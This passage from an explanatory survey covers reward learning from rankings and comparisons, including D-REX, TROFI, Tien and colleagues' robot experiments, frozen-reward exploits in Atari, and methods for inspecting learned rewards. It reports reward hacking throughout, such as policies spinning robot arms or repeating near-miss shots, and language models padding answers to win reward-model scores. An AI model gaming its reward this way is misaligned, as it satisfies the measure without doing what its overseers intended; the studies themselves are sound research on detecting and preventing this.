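4. Learn a reward from these rankings with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

For Atari, the researchers used five noise levels with 20 recordings at each. They checked the copy's true score and found that it fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

Adding noise provides the comparison with other actions that learnfun lacked. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the ranking gives no reason to reward or penalize it, so D-REX can ignore a clock that ticks at the same rate whatever the player does. Patashu suggested something similar for playfun. But if random actions kill the player sooner, the less noisy recordings last longer and show later times, so D-REX could still reward the clock. It could also reward a chime that accompanies every point, because the chime and the points both become rarer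 as noise increases. D-REX would even reward a harmless quirk of the demonstrator, such as always waiting on the left side of the screen, because random actions disrupt that too.

Brown and colleagues ran into the survival problem in practice. The learned reward often gave a small amount for staying alive, and some policies accumulated reward by staying at the start screen. They fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below everything else. As they acknowledge, this gives the program some knowledge about the task, though doing nothing is a poor choice in most games. D-REX also kept the T-REX start rule for its Atari clips.

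The D-REX experiments included other policies trained without demonstrations, on a reward of one point per step, to check whether D-REX had learned more than a reward for survival.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
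| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the survival reward in every game except Pong, so its rankings contributed something. But the survival reward also beat the best demonstration in three games. In those games, beating the demonstrator doesn't show that a program has inferred the demonstrator's goal, since a reward that only counts time survived can do the same.

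Enduro and Seaquest are more informative because a player can prolong either game indefinitely by doing nothing. The survival reward was useless in both, while D-REX beat the best demonstration. This is good evidence that D-REX's reward depended on more than time, although the idle recordings may be partly responsible.

### What newer methods have changed

More recent work keeps the ranking idea but changes how programs obtain or use the reward. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) use T-REX in *TROFI* for programs that can't practice and have only a fixed collection of recordings. They learn a reward from a ranked subset, use it to label every step in the collection, and train a policy on the labeled data. Their clips start at random times, without the T-REX start rule.

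Across 12 collections of simulated robot recordings and one from a 3D city game, policies trained on the learned reward scored 1,052 in total, compared with 1,026 for the true reward and 468 for a constant reward. The comparison slightly favors TROFI because, for each collection, the researchers used the number of ranked recordings that had worked best in earlier tests. They think the learned reward sometimes did better than the true one because it made total future reward easier to estimate. This helps training but doesn't make the learned reward a more accurate account of the goal.

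The city game results are weak evidence about the learned reward, because a constant reward scored 33.1, nearly as much as the learned reward (34.5) and the true reward (34.4). The training method penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones, so a policy can do well by staying close to good data. That penalty should also make it harder for a policy to exploit a rewarded by-product, but training without practice can't reveal that rewarding the by-product was a mistake.

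TROFI needs few rankings. With 5% of the recordings ranked (ten recordings for one robot), scores usually fell slightly and sometimes rose. Moving 20% of the recordings to the wrong place in the ranking reduced the score from 92.5 to 90.0 in one robot task. As in most of the T-REX experiments, the rankings came from the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with human rankings.

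Other researchers have also used noise to rank behavior, as D-REX does. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on detecting unusual behavior, trains a T-REX reward on behavior ranked by how much noise was added to an expert policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". On simulated robots, the method matched or beat earlier methods that learn from ratings or preferences. Ratings may be easier for people to give, but the program can still use a by-product that rises with the ratings to help predict them.

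Combining rankings with ordinary demonstrations can cause a different problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives an example with three behaviors, where C is best, B is second and A is worst. The program is given demonstrations of B and C and a ranking that puts C above B. It can fit the ranking by giving B a low reward and explain the demonstrations by giving C a high one, which leaves little to push A's reward down. The learned reward may therefore rank A above B. A learner that hasn't discovered C would then stick with A, because trying B lowers its reward.

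### Answer length in language models

Developers of language models use the same Bradley-Terry arithmetic when they train a reward model on people's choices between two answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are overrepresented among the chosen ones, so the number of words gains weight much as the clock does in the snapshots. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that judges may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and that a model trained on the resulting reward can score higher by padding its answers. *PIKA* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest answer won for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can contain more of what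 the reader needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, but both also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices, especially where people preferred the longer answer.

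## Experiments where the true reward is known

When people prefer the longer of two answers, it is hard to tell how much of that preference the length deserves, because nobody has written down exactly what those people want. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by starting from a reward that the learning program never sees:

1. Write a reward function for a simulated task. This is the true reward.
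2. Record behavior of varying quality, and label the better recording in each pair by comparing their true rewards.
3. Fit a reward to these labels.
4. Train a policy on the learned reward.
5. Score the policy with the true reward.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared artificial labels like these with human ones on Atari games. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of artificial ones, or slightly worse. Artificial labels are therefore a reasonable substitute for human ones, though they can make results look slightly better.

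### Separating a bad reward from bad training

A poor score in step 5 can come from a wrong reward or from failed training. To tell which, Tien and colleagues train a second policy on the true reward and compare how much the two policies earn under the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward earns more, training worked and the learned reward is wrong. If the policy trained on the true reward earns more, training failed to find behavior that earns a higher learned reward.

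Their results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show why this matters. In the table, "learner" is the policy trained on the learned reward, and "reference" is the policy trained on the true reward.

| Comparisons used | Learned reward: learner | Learned reward: reference | True reward: learner | True reward: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
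| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

The learner trained on the reward from the largest dataset had the lowest true score. This poor result came from training, since the reward gave the reference policy four times as much as it gave the learner. With 780 comparisons, the reward itself was wrong, because it gave more to the slower runner.

A learned reward that passes this check by ranking the two policies correctly might still assign an even higher value to some terrible behavior that neither policy tried.

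### Accurate predictions and poor behavior

Earlier evidence of rewards going wrong in this way came mostly from anecdotes and short sections of papers on other topics. Tien and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. Their three main tasks are reaching (moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

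The recordings came from a policy trained on the true reward, with some of its actions replaced by random ones, from none of them to all of them. The largest dataset had 324 recordings, which give 52,326 pairs. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
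| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the poor policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the reference policy did, so bad policy training doesn't explain these failures. In reaching, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

More data helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but made little difference in the other tasks. The comparisons are less varied than their number implies, because every pair comes from the same few hundred recordings, which all mix skilled and random actions.

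In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the recordings, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. To use invented numbers, suppose the bonus is 0.01 points per unit of speed and no recorded arm moves faster than 10. Speed then adds at most 0.1 points per step, which is too little to change many comparisons. But a policy that spins at a speed of 1,000 collects 10 points per step, which may be more than it could earn by reaching the target. A small error can therefore pass the accuracy test and then dominate the behavior. The reward learned in the experiment correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach, but it scored the spinning arm above both.

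The feeding robot described earlier moved the spoon behind the patient's head because its reward used a signed difference instead of distance. The scratching robot's reward had a similar error in how it treated position. It also gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tip near the itch.

### Irrelevant and missing variables

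The learned reward for the reaching task took 13 inputs, eight of which, including the joint angles and speeds, were not part of the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the policy performed much better, and the more of them they left in, the worse it performed. Removing all eight also slightly raised accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against these variables.

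Removing irrelevant variables did not help in the feeding task. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which the program has to compute from the differences in position along three axes. Those differences are relevant, so they stayed in, and the learned reward could still use a signed difference in place of distance.

A by-product therefore isn't always a separate variable that someone could delete. It can be the wrong function of a variable that matters.

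Leaving out relevant variables caused a bigger failure. In another feeding experiment, the researchers hid the information about the food from the learned reward, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without the food information, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing variables were needed to learn the right reward but not to do the task. Some of the labels depended on the hidden food information, and the learned reward put extra weight on a joint angle and two parts of the action, none of which mattered.

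### Larger networks and imperfect judges

The 97.3% success rate is much higher than the 60.3% in the main feeding result, probably because the reward network was larger. Tien and colleagues measured how far each policy strayed from the recorded behavior, and they list the same figure, 4.732, for the 97.3% experiment and for a network with three layers of 256 units. The main results used two layers, of 128 and 64 units. If so, the larger network fixed most of the feeding failure, and removing irrelevant variables could have helped only a little, because the same figure appears for the feeding reward that still had them.

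Performance improved steadily with network size only for feeding with the largest dataset. In reaching, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

The researchers also simulated four imperfect judges. One chose at random in proportion to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to earlier steps, one skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policy performance fell sharply, although accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. With the judge who chose at random and the one who skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge. The random judge mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs.

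To see what had gone wrong, they measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, using a measure that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. They did this once on behavior like that in the recordings and once on the states the policies visited in training.

| Learned reward | Distance on recorded behavior | Distance on states from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.165 | 0.130 |
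| Random judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The random judge produced a reward that was closer to the true reward on recorded behavior but further from it in the states the policy visited. The larger network showed the same pattern. In both comparisons, a test on similar recordings would rank the wrong reward higher.

The damage from so few wrong labels is surprising, since T-REX, the ranking method in the previous section, tolerated about 15% wrong pairs with a hopping robot. It may have done so because the robot only had to move forward quickly, which a single variable captures. HalfCheetah has a similar goal, and Tien and colleagues likewise found its reward easy to learn once they had enough data.

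Itch scratching was the hardest task. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the target, move far enough from the previous point of contact and not press too hard. The learned reward received all the measurements needed to detect a successful scratch, but it still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant variables. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a variable called "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. This suggests that the program had trouble combining the measurements and learned more easily from simple variables that rose and fell with success. But the new variable also gave the program much of the answer, and a person could not usually provide such a variable for a task without a written reward.

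### Freezing the reward

A program can also collect comparisons while it trains the policy, so that a judge can mark down bad behavior as it appears. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters. They froze the learned rewards from successful runs on nine games and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than the originals. The learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

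Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only with frozen rewards, and concluded that continuing feedback was effective at preventing them in these games. Tien and colleagues also tried adding feedback, but their policies remained poor after 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten recordings from the latest policy, added comparisons that included these recordings, and updated the reward and the policy. Tien and colleagues call this test preliminary, and it started from a reward that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't rule out better results from feedback given throughout training.

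They also tried penalizing behavior that strayed from the recordings. They trained a classifier to recognize unfamiliar behavior and subtracted its estimate from the reward. This didn't help, because the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well.

McKinney and colleagues studied frozen rewards in more detail. For each setting in HalfCheetah, they trained 50 new policies, five on each of ten learned rewards. New policies did worse when the original policy had trained for longer between rounds of comparisons. This seems to conflict with the good HalfCheetah rewards that Tien and colleagues learned from their larger datasets, but Tien's recordings ranged from expert to completely random behavior, whereas McKinney's longer training runs produced mostly good running.

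McKinney and colleagues used a grid with two rooms that was small enough to calculate the best policy for any learned reward, so they could rule out bad training. The true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer one, and the learned reward was sometimes high there by accident. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. When they averaged five networks, every new policy in the 20 runs did at least as well as its original. Averaging helped because the five networks tended not to make the same accidental errors. It should help less with a by-product that misleads all five in the same way.

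### Experiments with a planted by-product

Other researchers create the misleading correlation themselves, so they know which by-product to look for. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* does this with six small grid tasks. In three of them, the player carries a glass of water, which ripples while the player moves and settles when the player stops. Good players walk to the goal and stop there, so calm water is correlated with success. A program that learns to reward calm water can produce a player that stands still anywhere. Before the test in the other three, the goal is usually in the same place, or the key the player must fetch is usually yellow.

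The same method sometimes learned the goal and sometimes the by-product, depending on the random seed. In a task where the player had to cross a row of lava, the standard method's average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. In a separate experiment with 25 runs, where an average return of 10 or less counted as failure, the standard method failed in 6 runs. The paper's own method, which chooses informative comparisons and builds a full ranking from them, failed in 2. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

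More data helped the standard method in the lava task. It still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons instead of the usual 300, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as the new method's. The recordings came from policies at three skill levels, so some probably showed a player stopping away from the goal, and a larger sample would include more of these.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) left no such exceptions in their training data. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colors and tested whether the learned reward still ranked pairs of recordings correctly. Accuracy would be 100% for a reward that followed only size and 0% for one that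 followed only color.

| Task | Measurements, original colors | Measurements, swapped colors | Images, original colors | Images, swapped colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

The "measurements" columns are for rewards that received each cube's size, color and position as numbers. These rewards used size to some extent in every task and hardly used color in pushing. The comparisons gave no reason to choose size over color, so the outcome must have depended on how the network learned. Rewards that received images relied much more on color, possibly because color is easier than size to read from pixels.

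Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, using a version of the method that learned picking and placing together. Increasing the number from 200 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy with swapped colors from 57.3% to 69.3% in picking and from 66.7% to 76.7% in placing. Most of the gain in placing had come by 500 comparisons. We should expect this when every new comparison repeats the same correlation.

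Tests with a changed correlation may also predict behavior better than ordinary held-out tests. In another set of simulated robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward's accuracy outside its training conditions and the success of policies trained on it. This evidence is limited because they compared only four learning methods.

### When more comparisons don't help

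A by-product can keep its weight even when it is imperfectly linked to the goal. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens with unlimited data. The paper studies a method that trains language models directly on comparisons, but with a weighted sum of features the math is the same as for the Bradley-Terry model. The result is an approximation for small differences in reward.

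For each pair, let c be the amount by which the goal variable is higher in the preferred recording, and let s be the same difference for the by-product. Writing E for an average over all pairs, and assuming that the two don't move in perfect lockstep, the by-product's weight is proportional to

E[c²] × E[s] − E[c × s] × E[c]

Suppose E[c] = 1, E[c²] = 2 and E[s] = 0.5. If the by-product rises half as much as the goal, plus unrelated noise, then E[c × s] = 1 and the by-product's weight is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the by-product is instead higher in preferred recordings by the same average amount whatever the goal does, then E[c × s] = 0.5 and its weight is positive, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

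In this approximation, a by-product gets no weight if the goal fully explains why it is higher in the preferred recordings. A judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on the goal would produce data like this, so enough comparisons from that judge would remove the by-product. Moya and colleagues show that the weight is nonzero in almost all other cases. For example, people may pick longer answers partly because they are longer, or a researcher may happen to record all the good behavior in front of a blue background. More data then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward zero.

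### How often the learned reward is wrong

These studies count different things, so we can't add their results together.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | Tasks where the largest dataset gave a misidentified reward | 4 of 5 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Games where new policies exploited a frozen reward | 3 of 9 |
| *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* | Failed runs with the standard method | 6 of 25 |
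| Hwang and colleagues | Tasks where swapping colors cut accuracy by more than 10 points, using measurements | 3 of 4 |
| Hwang and colleagues | The same, using images | 4 of 4 |

The five tasks in the first row are the three main tasks plus HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely. In Lunar Lander, the policy trained on the learned reward scored −747, compared with 179 for the reference policy. With the smallest dataset, the method misidentified the rewards for all five tasks.

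None of these studies estimates how often learned rewards go wrong in general. Tien and colleagues say they looked for tasks that show the problem, so four out of five can't be taken as the rate for tasks picked at random. The grid tasks and the colored cubes have a misleading correlation by design. So does a recent language-model experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), where details such as a hotel's age go with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test.

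The Atari games are the closest to an ordinary sample, because six of the nine came from earlier work. Ibarz and colleagues added the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they are hard to explore. The frozen reward failed in all three added games and in none of the other six.

Artificial labels also leave out some of the mistakes people make. When Ibarz and colleagues used human judges, the policies did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than with artificial labels. Despite instructions to consider only the outcome of each clip, the judges sometimes favored clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere promising. In some cases, the resulting rewards left the player repeating actions that achieved nothing.

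## Inspecting what a learned reward responds to

Inspecting a learned reward may reveal that it depends on a by-product before any policy has exploited it. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues applied three inspection methods to rewards computed by neural networks. They believed they were the first to do so.

### Gradients, blurring and altered inputs

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward would change if one input changed very slightly. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so if the reward is 0.15 × score + 0.20 × clock, the gradient for the clock is 0.20 in every state. In a neural network the gradient varies between states, so researchers compute it for one state at a time and, if the state is an image, draw it as a map over the pixels. Tien and colleagues used gradients to see which variables their learned rewards for reaching and feeding relied on.

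The gradient measures only how the reward responds to small changes. Suppose a reward adds a bonus of 10 at every step once the clock passes 60. At a reading of 30 or 90, a tiny change in the clock doesn't change the reward, so the gradient is zero even though the clock may account for most of the total reward.

For images, researchers can instead blur one region at a time and record how much the reward changes. This suits game screens, where a ball or a number covers many neighboring pixels. Blurring shows where the information is but not how the reward depends on it. For example, blurring a score display could change the output whether the reward rises with the score or responds to any change in the digits. Blurring also produces images the game never would, and a network may respond to them oddly.

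To test a specific guess about what rule the reward follows, a researcher can alter an input so that the guessed rule and the intended one give different answers, then check the reward's output. This takes more work and covers only the rules somebody has thought of. Michaud and colleagues recommend using the maps to form guesses and altered inputs to test them.

Researchers often explain a policy with saliency maps without testing the explanation by experiment. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers that used these maps to explain game-playing policies. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three had more direct experimental evidence. They also tested the maps on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. They changed the score display in four ways, such as resetting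 it to zero every few steps or making it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the policy's performance to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same, so they showed that the displayed score mattered but not how the policy used it.

### A reward for hiding the goal

In one of Michaud's grid games, the player has to reach a goal block, which appears at random in one of two opposite corners. The true reward is 1 when the player covers the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers used recordings of an expert policy to train a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. This should be easier than learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons, because the network receives the true reward as its label.

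The game's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the player covers it in the second, but the gradient was large only for the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal block is visible after the move and 0 if one is. Both rules fit the recordings because the player hides the only goal block by standing on it, but tests with altered images distinguished them.

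| Altered image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the player on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The first two results match the guess. The third goes beyond it, suggesting that every extra visible block lowers the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that common kinds of neural network continue in a straight line far from their training data, which may have happened here.

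The researchers then trained policies in a version of the game with a goal block in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the player reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, while the true reward would have been 1 at a goal and 0 otherwise. Yet policies trained on the two rewards performed almost equally well. Standing on one block still hides it, so the learned reward still rises when the player reaches a goal.

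In a different game, the same error could ruin the policy. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the player reaches it. A player trained on the learned reward would go to that object, leaving no true reward to collect.

### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games from the four latest frames. In Breakout, blurring the ball usually had the largest effect. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display was the most important region.

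The difference comes from when the games update the score. Seaquest changes the display on the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout changes it one step later, so the latest frame still shows the old score when the player earns a point, and the network has to use the ball and the bricks.

Breakout's delay would give less protection in preference learning, because counting a point one step late changes a clip's total only if the clip ends before the point is counted. This is a good reason to hide the score, as the T-REX researchers did.

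When Michaud and colleagues erased the score from the screen, the Breakout reward's outputs stayed the same, but the Seaquest reward's outputs became much noisier. They then trained policies with and without the score display.

| Game | Score on screen | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | No | 259 | 90 |
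| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 |

Erasing the display lowered the scores of policies trained on the learned rewards by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout. The heat maps had correctly predicted that the Seaquest reward's outputs would change, but the policy's score fell more in Breakout. Erasing the display doesn't affect the true reward, yet policies trained on that reward also scored lower without the display, so some of the decline must have come from policy training.

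The Seaquest result is less reassuring than the grid result. Even with the score visible, the policies trained on learned rewards earned only about 40% as much as those trained on the true rewards.

### Near misses in three Atari games

In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, new policies exploited frozen rewards learned from demonstrations and comparisons in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers had replaced the score display with a black background. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which programs meet an objective as written but not its purpose, describes what the policies did and credits the descriptions to Jan Leike, one of the researchers.

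| Game | What the learned reward paid for | What the player was supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | Shots that narrowly miss a spider | Shoot the spider |
| Montezuma's Revenge | A move that seems to lead to grabbing a key | Grab the key |
| Private Eye | Actions that seem to lead to catching a suspect | Catch the suspect |

These policies repeated the lead-up to an event that scores points; none of them was running up a clock or another counter on the screen. Ibarz and colleagues compared clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. If nearly every recorded approach to the key ends with the player taking it, a reward for approaching the key and a reward for taking it give most clips the same total. A new policy can then approach the key repeatedly without ever taking it.

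Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they also blamed poor timing for the exploits. But the descriptions in the list come from watching the policies play. A more direct test would compare the learned reward on two clips that are identical until the last moment, when one shot hits the spider and the other misses.

Human judges caused a different problem. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game doesn't, and the resulting policy was passive. In these cases the learned reward may have captured the judges' preferences quite well. Inspection would show that it responds to hits and deaths, but somebody would still have to decide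 whether it should respond to them.

### Showing another way the game could have gone

Editing an image can create a situation that no sequence of actions would produce. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) avoid this in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* by changing the player's actions instead. Their program returns to a moment in a recording, tries other actions from there, and shows both versions with their average rewards. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer might guess that the reward penalizes swerving.

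The program searches for pairs of similar behaviors whose rewards differ a lot. It also gives priority to short, realistic pairs that start at important decisions and differ from those it has already shown.

The researchers tested this on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid game about rescuing people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human viewer. It received 800 pairs, described by 46 handmade features, and then predicted the average rewards of new recordings. Its predictions correlated with the learned reward at 0.60 at most, so the explanations left out much of what the reward responded to. The reward was also noisy, often giving different values to situations that looked alike.

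Wehner and colleagues tested one reward in one game, without human viewers. They measured how well the explanations helped to predict the reward, not whether they helped to reveal that it was wrong. The method may also be poor at revealing that a reward depends on elapsed time. In the version that did best, both members of a pair start at the same moment and have the same length, so any reward that depends only on time cancels out of the comparison.

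### Editing answers for language reward models

Much of the recent work on inspection concerns reward models for language models. Some researchers look for recognizable features inside the network, while others edit answers and see how the score changes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation names a specific behavior, such as breaking a solution into steps, and has to pass two tests:

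1. Another language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, and the score should rise.
2. It removes the behavior from the higher-scoring answer, and the score should fall.

He and colleagues use explanations that pass both tests as good examples for further training. On one reward model, the best resulting explainer passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. So a plausible explanation can still fail, even when it comes from a model trained to explain. Some failures may also come from the editing, since it is hard to change one aspect of an answer without changing others.

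He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to identify six likely by-products in another reward model. These included padding, polished wording, repeating details from the question, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. An accurate range can be useful, so whether it counts as a by-product depends on the answer. The researchers used a language model to help filter out behaviors that seemed to reflect real quality.

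They then added the by-products to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on a benchmark of misleading answers rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised the score to 76.2, so the list of by-products accounts for only 2.5 points of the improvement.

### Missed errors and false alarms

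Ibarz and colleagues calculated the lowest prediction error that the labels in each game allowed. The rewards for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had errors fairly close to this minimum, yet new policies exploited both. Points are rare in these games, so many comparisons were between two clips in which nothing happened, and predicting a tie between them gives little information about how the reward treats a near miss.

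In Enduro, the error was more than four times the limit, but the policy played better than the human demonstrator. The game awards points continuously for speed, so clips that look almost identical can differ by a point. The learned reward missed many of these small differences but captured important events such as crashes. By altering inputs, researchers can test the reward on the cases that matter, such as a near miss or a crash, even if they are rare in the data.

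Inspection also raises false alarms by picking up differences that don't affect the best policy. In the corridor example from the section on ambiguity, the second reward gives nothing for reaching the exit, so someone inspecting it could easily think the program had failed to infer the goal.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) describes a program that tries to remove such differences before anyone inspects the reward. The program searches for a potential function that makes the reward simpler without changing the best policy. One version favors rewards that are mostly close to zero, and another favors rewards that change little from step to step. In a grid game with a single goal, Jenner and Gleave altered the true reward by adding various potentials, including a random one. Each time, the program recovered a reward close to the original.

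The program was less successful with learned rewards. In the grid games, rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy after the program had processed them. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, it made the learned rewards simpler but could not remove all the noise. The program had produced clean results from disguised versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably shows real errors in the learned rewards.

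Some of those errors may still be harmless in a particular game, because potentials cover only the changes that are safe in every environment. The program could remove more if it also allowed changes that are safe only in the current game, but the simplified reward might then hide an error that matters elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave also warn that adding a potential can make training easier or harder, so a policy trained on the original reward may not behave as one would expect from the simplified version.

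## Robot progress models trained on elapsed time

Robot tasks rarely come with a score. A progress model provides a similar signal by estimating how much of a task is complete, usually from camera images and a description of the task. Training one requires a target number for every frame of video, and the easiest way to get these numbers is from elapsed time. Researchers take a recording of a successful attempt and label each frame as slightly closer to completion than the one before.

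For frame t of a recording T frames long, the usual label is

progress = t / T

The label is 0.5 halfway through the recording, whatever the robot is doing. Murphy's learnfun had to search memory for a quantity that rose this steadily, whereas a progress model is trained to predict one.

Some models estimate the change between two moments instead. Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, a system that controls robot hands and scores its own planned actions, label a segment of a successful recording with its length divided by the time remaining when it starts:

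relative progress = Δt / (T − t)

A segment's label is the share of the remaining work that it completes, assuming that work proceeds at a constant rate. In a recording of 100 frames, a 10-frame segment is labeled 0.1 if it starts at frame 0, 0.2 if it starts at frame 50 and 1 if it starts at frame 90. The label contains the same information as t/T. At frame 50, half the task remains, so a segment labeled 0.2 leaves 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the task, which matches t/T = 0.6 at frame 60. The formula doesn't account for failures, so Bi and colleagues add failed and irrelevant recordings as negative examples.

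### From goal proximity to general models

*Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early version called goal proximity. The method assumes that every demonstration ends in success and labels the state at step t with δ^(T−t), where δ = 0.95. The final state, at step T, gets 1, a state 10 steps earlier gets 0.60, and a state 50 steps earlier gets 0.08. Goal proximity is therefore an estimate of value, as in the corridor example. The method rewards the learner when goal proximity increases.

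They also gave the label 0 to every state from the learner's own attempts. This makes a clock a less useful predictor, because a reading of 80 now has a high label in the demonstrations but 0 in the learner's attempts. A state that is equally common in both ends up with half its original label, since that value minimizes the total squared error. However, *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that everything new the learner tries then gets a low proximity, including shortcuts to the goal.

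The survey by Zhang and colleagues groups goal proximity with VIP, a 2023 method that learns to represent images so that the distance between the current image and a goal image reflects how reachable the goal is. Later models mostly build on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and already contain much knowledge about everyday tasks. These later models include GVL (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, 2024), VLAC (*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) and *RoboReward* (2026). *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains another on more than a million recordings. *SARM* (2025) is more specialized and relies on people to mark the stages of each task.

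| Model | Input | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal proximity | Current state | δ^(T−t) in demonstrations, 0 in the learner's attempts |
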